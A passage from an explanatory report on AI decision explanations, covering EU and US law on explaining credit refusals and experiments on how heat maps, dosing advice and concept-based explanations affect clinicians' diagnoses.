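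Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it adds nothing for credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Article 86 should matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading an AI system's ranking. A person made the final choice, so the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR, and recruitment has no equivalent of the credit directive.

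That applicant will probably have to wait. The AI Act's remaining provisions generally began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a guide by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. But an amendment that came into force a week earlier postponed the obligations for high-risk systems of this kind from that date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats December 2027 as the date from which people can use it in practice.

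The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these are still under negotiation, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. So for now, CK's right remains as the Court described it.

### Refusal letters in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Shanklin and colleagues. A lender that refuses credit, or makes the terms of existing credit worse, must give the customer an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, requires those reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the pass mark or did not meet the bank's internal standards.

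The notice must also give the lender's real reasons. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues link this to the Act's purpose of preventing discrimination. Without this rule, a lender could refuse someone because of her race and blame the length of her credit history.

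In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued a circular telling lenders that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full when they used complex algorithms. A lender could not excuse a vague notice by saying that its model was too opaque to explain. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against choosing the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form if it was not the real one. For example, if a bank cut a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

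The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the 2023 guidance as withdrawn too, while the duty in the Act remains. The circulars interpreted existing law, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, whatever kind of model they use. But lenders no longer have a clear public statement of how the bureau would apply the rule to AI, and the bureau may enforce it less strictly.

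The rule leaves lenders a good deal of freedom in choosing the reasons. Under the commentary, lenders may use several methods, including comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Two banks with the same model could therefore lawfully send the same woman different reasons.

Under the commentary, a lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may list "length of residence" without indicating whether it was too short. The invented loan applicant could receive a letter listing all three of her faults and still not learn that lowering her debt alone would get her the loan. A European lender that followed the Court's suggestion might tell her that, but leave out the late payments.

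| Law | When it applies | What the person can expect |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A significant decision made solely by automated means | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check for a loan that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, and a review if she asks for one |
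| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, in practice from December 2027 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit or worsens its terms | The specific principal reasons, taken from the factors actually scored |

### Whether a lawful explanation helps

A refused customer may want to qualify next time, or she may want to challenge a decision she thinks was wrong. Researchers call the first aim recourse and the second contestability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contesting as backward-looking, because the customer is trying to change a decision the company has already made. Telling her what to do differently in future may not help her do that.

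*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the usual explanation methods cannot show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and tells her that she would have got it if her income were £100 higher. She may object that two people whose incomes differ by £100 should be treated alike. Even if she is right, the mistake may be the bank's willingness to lend to the other person, in which case it should have refused both. A sharp boundary is also sometimes justified. A lender may treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

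An explanation from LIME, which approximates the model near one file, has the same limitation. It might show that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if her intuition is correct and LIME's approximation is close enough, the model must be wrong about some file similar to hers, though it may be right about hers. Most models make some mistakes, so an error on a similar file gives the bank little reason to reverse its decision.

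The argument is about what an explanation can prove, and an explanation that falls short of proof can still be useful. An odd explanation might persuade a bank employee to look at the file again, and that employee might find a real error. But the argument does count against treating a counterfactual or a list of attributions as all a customer needs to contest a refusal, which is how a company might read the ruling in CK's case.

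Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give the company a reason, by its own standards, to change its decision. The simplest is evidence that its data are wrong. The bank may have recorded an out-of-date job, or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. An error matters most if correcting it would change the outcome, and the applicant cannot always tell whether it would. In the invented bank model, correcting a mistake about her debt would get her the loan, but correcting one about her late payments would not. The researchers therefore want applicants to be able to run a limited number of corrected files through the model.

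The company may also have overlooked something relevant. CK might have years of paid phone bills that Dun & Bradstreet's score did not take into account. A student whose essay was flagged by cheating-detection software might have earlier drafts with dates on them. The model never learned to use such evidence, so there is no formula for how much it should count, and the customer and the company have to debate it. Freiesleben and colleagues think companies should be especially willing to listen when their model is not very accurate or is uncertain about the person.

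Their other proposal uses the fact that a company could usually have trained many models that were equally good overall but disagreed about individuals. Suppose a bank trains ten such models, and seven would refuse the applicant while three would lend to her. If lending is the correct decision given her file, seven models are wrong. If refusing is correct, three are wrong. So a bank that picked one of the ten at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a model that was wrong about her. In general:

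minimum chance of error = the smaller of (share of models that would accept her, share that would refuse her)

The correct decision here is the one the bank would make if it knew the true probability of repayment for people with her file. The calculation assumes that her data are accurate and that the bank has no reason to prefer one of the models. It shows her and the bank that another equally reasonable choice of model could have changed the result, but not which decision is correct or whether she would repay. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes the related point that a model's uncertainty is not really an explanation of its decision, but can help someone argue that the decision should be overturned.

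Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all of this, since it lets them express their point of view and contest the decision. The ruling in CK's case supports them on access to personal data, but it does not cover comparing alternative models or letting customers run one. Companies would object to both, because training several models costs money and a customer who could run enough files might work out the company's method. Checking the data and accepting extra documents would be far cheaper, and would probably help someone in CK's position more than a better attribution.

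Górski argues that companies that send customers technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which they comply with the law on paper but the customer learns nothing she can use. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the result, not a description of the judge's brain activity while deciding the case. Górski calls this justification and wants lenders to provide it too.

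The supporting evidence is limited. In the studies Górski describes most fully, the people who struggled with technical explanations were lawyers, who did not know how to interpret a text in which software had marked the important passages. Refused borrowers might find technical explanations even harder, but they might also understand a short list of reasons better than the lawyers understood the marked-up text.

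Górski's comparison with judges also shows a risk of justification, because a judge can reach a verdict for one reason and write down another. A bank could similarly write a plausible letter about an applicant's debts when the model had refused her mainly because of her postcode. American law forbids this by limiting the stated reasons to the factors actually scored, and the Court's words "actually applied" should have the same effect in Europe. A lender could satisfy both Górski and the Court by starting with the factors the model used, then explaining why they are relevant to repayment and how the customer can dispute them.

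### How banks use explanations

Banks do not seem to have designed their explanation methods with customers in mind. Górski reports that financial institutions give explainability high priority, and that legal requirements are one of the main reasons they adopt internal rules about it. But in the research Górski cites, they use explanations mainly to improve their models and support their own developers. Banks also tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough and that their specialists can read directly, which Górski says matches personal experience in the field.

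A simple model makes it easier to write a letter that accurately explains how the model reached its result, but the letter may still not be useful. A customer who receives the weights of a readable scorecard may understand them no better than CK would have understood Dun & Bradstreet's formula. For more complex models, Górski draws on work by the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to argue that explanation methods give only a limited view of how a model reached its result. An engineer looking for faults can use that limited view because she can rerun the model to test her suspicion, but a customer has only one letter to go on when deciding whether to complain.

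A convincing letter may also discourage her from complaining when she should. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated a language model's explained answers as equally well justified whether the answers were right or wrong. Those were factual questions, and people may be more suspicious of a bank that has just refused them. But if refused customers respond in a similar way, the harm falls on those the bank refused by mistake, because their complaints could have succeeded. A bank that received fewer complaints after improving its letters could not tell from the total whether customers understood its decisions better or had stopped challenging mistaken ones. It would have to have staff check a sample of refusals for mistakes and see how many of the wrongly refused customers had complained.

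## Heat maps shown to hospital clinicians using a biased model

Unlike a refused borrower, a doctor can check a model's explanation against the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI software used in healthcare, wants developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it and catch mistakes, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at that university published a test of this idea in the medical journal *JAMA*. They gave hospital clinicians predictions from a badly flawed model, with heat maps that revealed the flaw, and the maps made little difference.

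### What the clinicians saw

In an online survey, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states each assessed nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, meaning that their lungs could not keep up with the body's needs. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have more than one of them. For each patient, the clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely each of the three diseases was.

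The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline. For the next six, they also saw a model's predictions, which scored each disease from 0 to 100. The predictions came from a sound model for three of these patients and a biased model for the other three, and the clinicians did not know which was which. For the ninth patient, they received advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

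trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the study's registration, describes three biases, of which each clinician met one. One model always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. Another gave a high heart failure score to everyone with a body mass index of at least 30. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. The scores for the other two diseases were the standard ones.

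The Hospitalist reports how accuracy changed from the baseline of 73%.

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model, prediction alone | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | about 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points. Showing them heat maps reduced that loss by about two points, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Without the maps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

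These figures also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If its model were sound for some patients and biased for others, clinicians who saw no heat maps would do worse with the AI than without it once about one in five patients received biased predictions. With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three, though the difference could be partly due to chance.

### How the maps were made

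The researchers used Grad-CAM, a common way of making heat maps for image models. Such a model contains many pattern detectors. Each one produces a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the X-ray. Grad-CAM takes these grids from a late layer of the model and works out how much the pneumonia score would rise if a detector's numbers rose slightly. The average over the grid is that detector's weight, and the heat in each square is:

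heat in square *p* = the larger of 0 and [ sum over detectors *k* of *w*(*k*) × *A*(*k*, *p*) ]

Here *w*(*k*) is the weight of detector *k*, and *A*(*k*, *p*) is its value in square *p*. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Suppose a model has only two detectors. One responds to cloudy lung and reads 4 in a square over the lung and 0 over the collarbone. The other responds to thin bone and reads 0 over the lung and 5 over the collarbone. A sound pneumonia model might give them weights of 2 and 0.1, so the heat is 8 over the lung and 0.5 over the collarbone. A model that has learned to detect old age might have the weights reversed, so the heat is 0.4 over the lung and 10 over the collarbone, and the map highlights the bone.

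The University of Michigan published a heat map from the experiment, which highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine on the X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. The researchers had trained the model behind this map to predict age, partly from signs such as low bone density, but presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The map therefore showed reasonably accurately which parts of the image the model had used.

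However, a Grad-CAM map shows where the model detected something but not what it was, so a bright patch over the lung could mean fluid, a scar or a tube. The map also leaves out evidence against the disease, because the formula turns negative totals into zero. The colour often spreads beyond the area that mattered because the original grid is coarse.

### Why clinicians did not act on them

Jabbour had expected the clinicians to notice the problem. She told The Hospitalist that the team had made it obvious by having the biased model rely entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. She said clinicians missed it because they have to understand both what a heat map is meant to show and what the particular one in front of them shows.

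Recognising the bias from a heat map took several steps. A clinician who saw bright collarbones had to realise that the model had used the bones, that bones don't indicate pneumonia, and that the score was therefore worthless. Working out that the model was detecting age would have taken still more thought. She could also have assumed that the model had used the lungs, since ribs overlap them on a chest X-ray and these maps are usually blurry. The software showed a map only when the score was above 50, so she could not compare maps for high and low scores.

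A clinician who dismissed the prediction still had to make the diagnosis. Without AI, the participants were wrong about a quarter of the time, so they often had no firm opinion to weigh against the model's.

The study has limits that could matter here. It was an online survey, so participants faced none of the pressure of a ward and couldn't order another scan or ask a real colleague. They were younger than average. They were also the people who decide on treatment, and other specialists might understand an X-ray heat map better.

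Radiologists interpret scans for a living, but even very experienced ones often follow wrong advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment didn't test heat maps, so the radiologists might still have spotted the bright collarbones on one.

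### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Doctors can reject bad AI advice when it is extreme enough, though explanations may do little to help them reject it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive-care doctors to treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each doctor worked in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's suggested doses and could revise their own.

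The researchers had written the AI's advice themselves. The doses it recommended were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for two. One unsafe recommendation was to give far more noradrenaline to a patient whose blood pressure was already raised. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from being carried out automatically, compared with 29% of the safe ones. In 92% of the unsafe cases, they said they would either stop the recommendation or ask for a senior opinion.

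The screen displayed four explanations beside each recommendation: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most important facts about the patient, and the three most influential training examples. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from eye-tracking glasses to find out whether doctors used these explanations. The glasses gave usable data for 19 doctors.

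The doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) against 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor noticeably more often. Afterwards they rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated an explanation highly had not looked at it more than those who rated it lower.

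The experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped, because every doctor saw them. The explanations were also identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them more closely would not necessarily have exposed the danger. The doctors more likely succeeded because they had just chosen a dose themselves and could see that the AI's was far from it. A high pneumonia score for a breathless 85-year-old does not stand out in the same way.

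Doctors can also be influenced by advice they reject. The doctors changed their noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from the doctors' own, so a larger change was possible. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might catch the error in a real hospital.

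### False reasons for an insulin dose

The sepsis experiment changed the advice and kept the explanations the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tested the reverse, adding explanations while the advice stayed the same. Its model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and the explanations use an extension of the Shapley value that credits pairs of features as well as single ones. Four junior and four more senior clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

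| | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| With the AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| With the dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians clearly did better with the full system than alone, mainly because the junior ones became more accurate. Adding the explanation moved the result from 1.01 to 0.89, but this change was not statistically significant. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so practice may account for some of the gain.

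For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the explanation with a false one without warning the clinicians. They shuffled the features and their contributions, so that the effect of yesterday's blood glucose might appear beside the patient's age, and had experts check that the result made no medical sense. The explanations became less helpful and in some cases harmful, especially for the junior doctors.

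So the content of an explanation can affect clinicians, though the *JAMA* result might have suggested otherwise. But it is unclear whether the false explanations misled these clinicians or made them more cautious. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so the score could fall when a doctor sensibly became less confident after reading a false explanation. A doctor might also have moved away from a good dose because the reasons given for it looked bad. When the advice and explanation don't match, she can tell that something is wrong but not which of the two to distrust. The experiment, with eight clinicians and ten cases, can't separate these possibilities.

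Another problem is that He and colleagues adjusted the genuine explanations until they agreed with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3 and his blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, which is medically backwards, so the researchers added a rule that made the effect positive. Across 40 cases, experts judged 52.5% of explanation items entirely correct before the adjustments and 74.3% after.

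"Correct" here means that an item agrees with medical knowledge, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful to how the model chose the dose. If the model had lowered the dose for a bad reason, the corrected explanation would hide the kind of error that the bright collarbones exposed. Doctors may well choose better doses with the corrected explanation as long as the model is good, but they lose a chance to find out when it isn't.

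### Whether clinicians can tell right advice from wrong

Clinicians can tell right AI advice from wrong to some extent, but not reliably enough to be a safeguard. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. In the studies that examined this, clinicians followed wrong recommendations less often than right ones and generally felt less confident after wrong advice. But wrong advice lowered their performance in nine of the ten studies that measured its effect. Two studies found that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice.

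Explanations did not reliably improve performance. Of the 13 studies that measured their effect, five found an improvement, six (including Jabbour's) found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Two others found that explaining wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI, as a hospital would want.

A count like this treats large and small studies alike, and some of the favourable results come from easy tests. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the advice was always right, so an explanation that merely made clinicians follow it more often would have looked like a success. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians' use of the AI changed over time. Jackson and colleagues suggest that feedback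 might help people learn when to trust a system, but none of the studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance.

### Better maps, training, or hiding the prediction

The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment may have helped little because Grad-CAM is crude and the participants had little practice with it. Sharper maps might help where the blur hides something, but these already showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the body. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of another kind of heat map, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. Researchers have also tried explanations in medical terms, so that doctors don't have to interpret colours.

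There is less evidence on training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they are also trained in AI. But in Jackson and colleagues' review, one study found that knowledge of AI made no difference to performance, and another found that it made performance worse. None of this work taught clinicians to interpret heat maps, so the idea that such training would help remains largely untested.

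Jabbour's next experiment hid the wrong predictions instead. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. For some clinicians, the software replaced unreliable predictions with a message that the model deferred to them. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, which no real hospital could do as well. They also hid a few right ones to make the test more realistic. The results below are for the diseases on which the software would withhold its prediction.

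| | Correct treatment decisions | Patients who needed treatment but did not get it | Patients treated without needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Unreliable prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Unreliable prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions ended the unnecessary treatment they had caused, but clinicians still left too many patients untreated. They may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. Before starting, they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this, so a brief instruction was evidently not enough.

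Among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools at work, hiding the predictions brought accuracy back to its original level, while the other 181 recovered only three of the 12 points they had lost. This gives some support to the idea that people can learn to use these systems. But Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference statistically, and the group that had used the tools included more fully qualified doctors, so medical training may explain part of the difference.

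Heat maps may be more useful before clinicians start using a model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. Researchers found this by examining how the model worked. Jabbour likewise wants researchers to look for bias before a hospital adopts a model. A developer can compare maps from hundreds of patients and notice that the collarbones are highlighted in older patients, a pattern a clinician can't see in a single map.

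## Explanations in the terms dermatologists use

A heat map shows a doctor where a model detected something, but not what it detected. Researchers at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg built a system that also names the feature. It classifies a magnified photograph of a skin mark as a melanoma (the cancer behind most skin-cancer deaths) or a nevus (an ordinary mole), and gives reasons that dermatologists already use, such as "grey patterns" or "white lines". An explanation like this, which uses the reader's own concepts, is called a concept-based explanation. The team tested the system on clinicians in two experiments. The first found more trust but no clear gain in accuracy, and the second found a small gain in accuracy.

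### How the model learned the terms

For the first version, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) used 3,611 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The researchers listed 18 features, ten pointing to melanoma and eight to nevus. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the diagnoses, then picked the features that explained each one and outlined where they appeared.

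The researchers trained the model to predict these features instead of the diagnosis. A fixed rule then gives a diagnosis of melanoma if the model finds two or more melanoma features. So a dermatologist who reads "grey patterns, black dots at the edge" sees the actual basis for the result, provided the model's "grey patterns" are what she would call grey patterns.

To make that more likely, the training also penalised the model for using the wrong part of the image. For each feature, the researchers produced a map with Grad-CAM, the method behind the chest X-ray maps, and compared it with the dermatologists' outline:

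overlap = 2 × (area in both) / (area of the map + area of the outline)

If the map covers 60 squares, the outline covers 40 and they share 30, the overlap is 0.6. Training then minimised:

penalty = error in naming the features + 10 × (1 − average overlap)

In the finished model, the average heat inside the mole was about 36 times the heat on the surrounding skin, compared with only four times in an ordinary model without this training. The difference matters because skin-cancer models can learn to rely on rulers and surgical pen marks, which tend to lie beside a mole.

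The user sees the diagnosis, a line of text for each feature, and the photograph with the relevant area outlined in white. The text also grades the evidence as strong or weaker. The researchers chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted found that a coloured map hid the mole, which made them keep switching between two pictures.

Providing these explanations reduced accuracy little, if at all. The model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi identified correctly, was 81%, against 80% for the ordinary model. With about 200 test images, each figure could be off by about five percentage points, so a modest loss is possible.

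An AI system that uses dermatologists' terms may still give different reasons than a dermatologist would. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features in the model's explanations overlapped with a clinician's by 0.27, about the same as the overlap between two clinicians (0.28). One annotator had explained most of the nevi with the label "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. The model learned to use this label as its most common explanation for a nevus diagnosis, and many of the clinicians who later used the system disagreed with that explanation.

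### More trust, about the same accuracy

In the second half of 2022, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, each judged 15 images in three rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. The images and their order stayed the same, at least two weeks passed between rounds, and nobody told the participants that they had seen the images before.

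| | No AI | Plain AI | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, 1 to 10 | – | about 7.5 | about 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's decision, 1 to 10 | – | about 6.7 | about 7.0 |

AI support without explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by six points. Adding explanations raised it by less than one more point, which could easily be chance, since 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. On average, clinicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI diagnosis, because the system alone scored 81%. They agreed with the system slightly more often when it gave explanations. They also agreed more often with its wrong diagnoses, but that increase could be chance too, because each clinician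 saw only a few of them.

The gains in confidence and trust shown in the table are real but small, about a quarter of a point on ten-point scales. Chanda and colleagues report them as increases of 12% and 18%, which sound larger, probably because they averaged the percentage change for each image. By that method, one rating that rises from 2 to 4 (up 100%) and another that falls from 4 to 2 (down 50%) give an average increase of 25%, although the average rating has not changed.

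It is also doubtful whether the extra trust went to the right cases. Clinicians rated their trust at 7.55 when they agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. But their trust was almost the same whether the system had strong evidence for at least one feature (6.95) or for none (6.96), even though the display showed them when the model was unsure. When both the clinician and the system diagnosed melanoma, clinicians tended to trust the system a little more if its reasons matched their own, so plausibility had some effect.

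The benefit of explanations seemed to depend on experience. Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained more from AI with explanations than from plain AI. Those who rarely practised dermoscopy did best with plain AI, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. Clinicians who don't know terms such as "pseudopod" may well be better off with just the diagnosis.

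### A small gain in the second experiment

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists diagnosed the images with an AI that gave no explanations and then, about three weeks later, diagnosed them again with one that did. There was no round without AI. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The gain of 2.8 points amounts to four or five more correct diagnoses among the 160 that ten dermatologists would make.

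The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes, using webcams for most and a dedicated device for 25. Without explanations, their eyes came to rest 14.2 times per image when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement led to about as much extra looking with explanations as without, so the explanations probably did not make disagreements easier to settle. In the sepsis simulation, doctors hardly looked longer at the explanations when the advice was dangerous. These figures can't show whether dermatologists behave differently, because they don't separate looks at the explanation from looks at the mole.

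### Why the two results differ

Chanda and colleagues offer three reasons why the second experiment found a gain. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, whereas the earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust. The model was better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. And the screen showed only the explanation the model was most confident about, which was easier to take in and more likely to be correct.

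The improvement in the model may have made its explanations more useful but less faithful, a drawback the paper says little about. The researchers wanted the model to learn from images that had a diagnosis but no annotated features, so they gave it one output for the diagnosis and a separate one for the features. The two-feature rule no longer links the two, and the model could call a mole a melanoma for reasons that the explanation leaves out.

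Another possible cause is practice. In both experiments, participants used the explained AI last, on images they had already judged. The researchers cite evidence that doctors seldom remember medical images, but it comes from radiology, and dermatologists could get better at the task without remembering the images. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw plain AI twice, which would have shown whether practice was the cause.

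The two results may not conflict, because a true gain of one or two points would fit both. By a rough calculation from the published significance tests, the true effect of the explanations could be anywhere from a loss of one point to a gain of three in the first experiment, and from a gain of about half a point to one of five in the second.

The 2024 experiment is the better guide to trust, because the researchers asked about trust and registered their analysis in advance. It supports the claim that explanations in dermatologists' own terms make them slightly more trusting and more confident. The 2025 experiment gives some reason to think that a better model with a simpler display also makes them slightly more accurate. Neither experiment closely resembles an ordinary clinic, where most moles are plainly harmless and the doctor knows the patient's history. The 2025 model also did much worse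 on images from a clinic it had not trained on, falling from 86.5% to 76.9%.

### The wider record in medical imaging

Most studies of AI explanations for medical images report good results, but few of the studies are strong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 such studies, not including either of the Chanda experiments. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly and improved decisions in 23 of 34. Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias, and 33 included ten clinicians or fewer.

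The figure for decisions also overstates the benefit of explanations, because the review counts improvements over having no AI at all. One of its successes is the experiment in which neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose by six points, but the heat map accounted for less than one point of that rise. When the heat map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. By the same count, the 2024 melanoma experiment would be a success for explanations, since accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.2%.

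The eight stronger studies are less encouraging than the whole set. In one, 28 clinicians assessed breast-cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the output harder to understand, did not increase trust and lowered accuracy. In another, 45 emergency doctors used an AI with heat maps on real chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it did not change their diagnoses.

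The evidence in the review is more promising for concept-based explanations, which appear in six studies. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used a system that explained its assessment of pregnancy scans by pointing out anatomical landmarks and judging the quality of the image. They found these explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases. Three studies of prostate scans allow a rough comparison between concept-based explanations and attributions such as heat maps. Ten radiologists rated the attributions poorly, mainly because the attributions marked the wrong places, and a companion study found that they didn't improve accuracy. Seven radiologists who used a concept-based system reported better understanding and trust, and scored the scans more accurately. But these studies tested different systems with very few users, and clinicians who find an explanation useful don't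 necessarily make better decisions with it.

Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two that found protection changed how doctors worked as well as what they saw. One gave them the arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases to compare before they decided.

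### When clinicians want a reason

Clinicians in interviews often want an explanation only in some cases. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a prototype that estimates the risk that treatment will fail to control the virus. One participant said they would open the explanation if the AI's estimate differed from their own, but probably not if the two matched.

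Opening the explanation only after disagreeing with the AI is a sensible use of a short appointment, and it fits the eye-tracking results, in which dermatologists looked longer when they disagreed with the system. But if the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, nobody opens the explanation. To catch shared errors, a clinic would also have to display explanations in some cases where the two agree, perhaps chosen at random.

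Others wanted an explanation because it might show them what to do. One participant, who could already judge the risk from the patient's viral load (the amount of virus in the blood), said, "I need something to intervene on." This participant wanted to see how much drug use, missed medication and homelessness each added to the risk, so that a social worker could look for housing if homelessness was the problem.

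The prototype's explanations come from LIME, which is not a safe way to answer that question. LIME estimates how the model's output changes with each feature. A model may link homelessness to treatment failure, but that link doesn't show whether housing would prevent the failure. A second participant explained that homeless patients often have nowhere to receive their medicine. If that is the main difficulty, delivering it to the clinic might help sooner than finding them a flat. The model doesn't include what the staff know about such difficulties, so the list of factors is better treated as questions to ask the patient.

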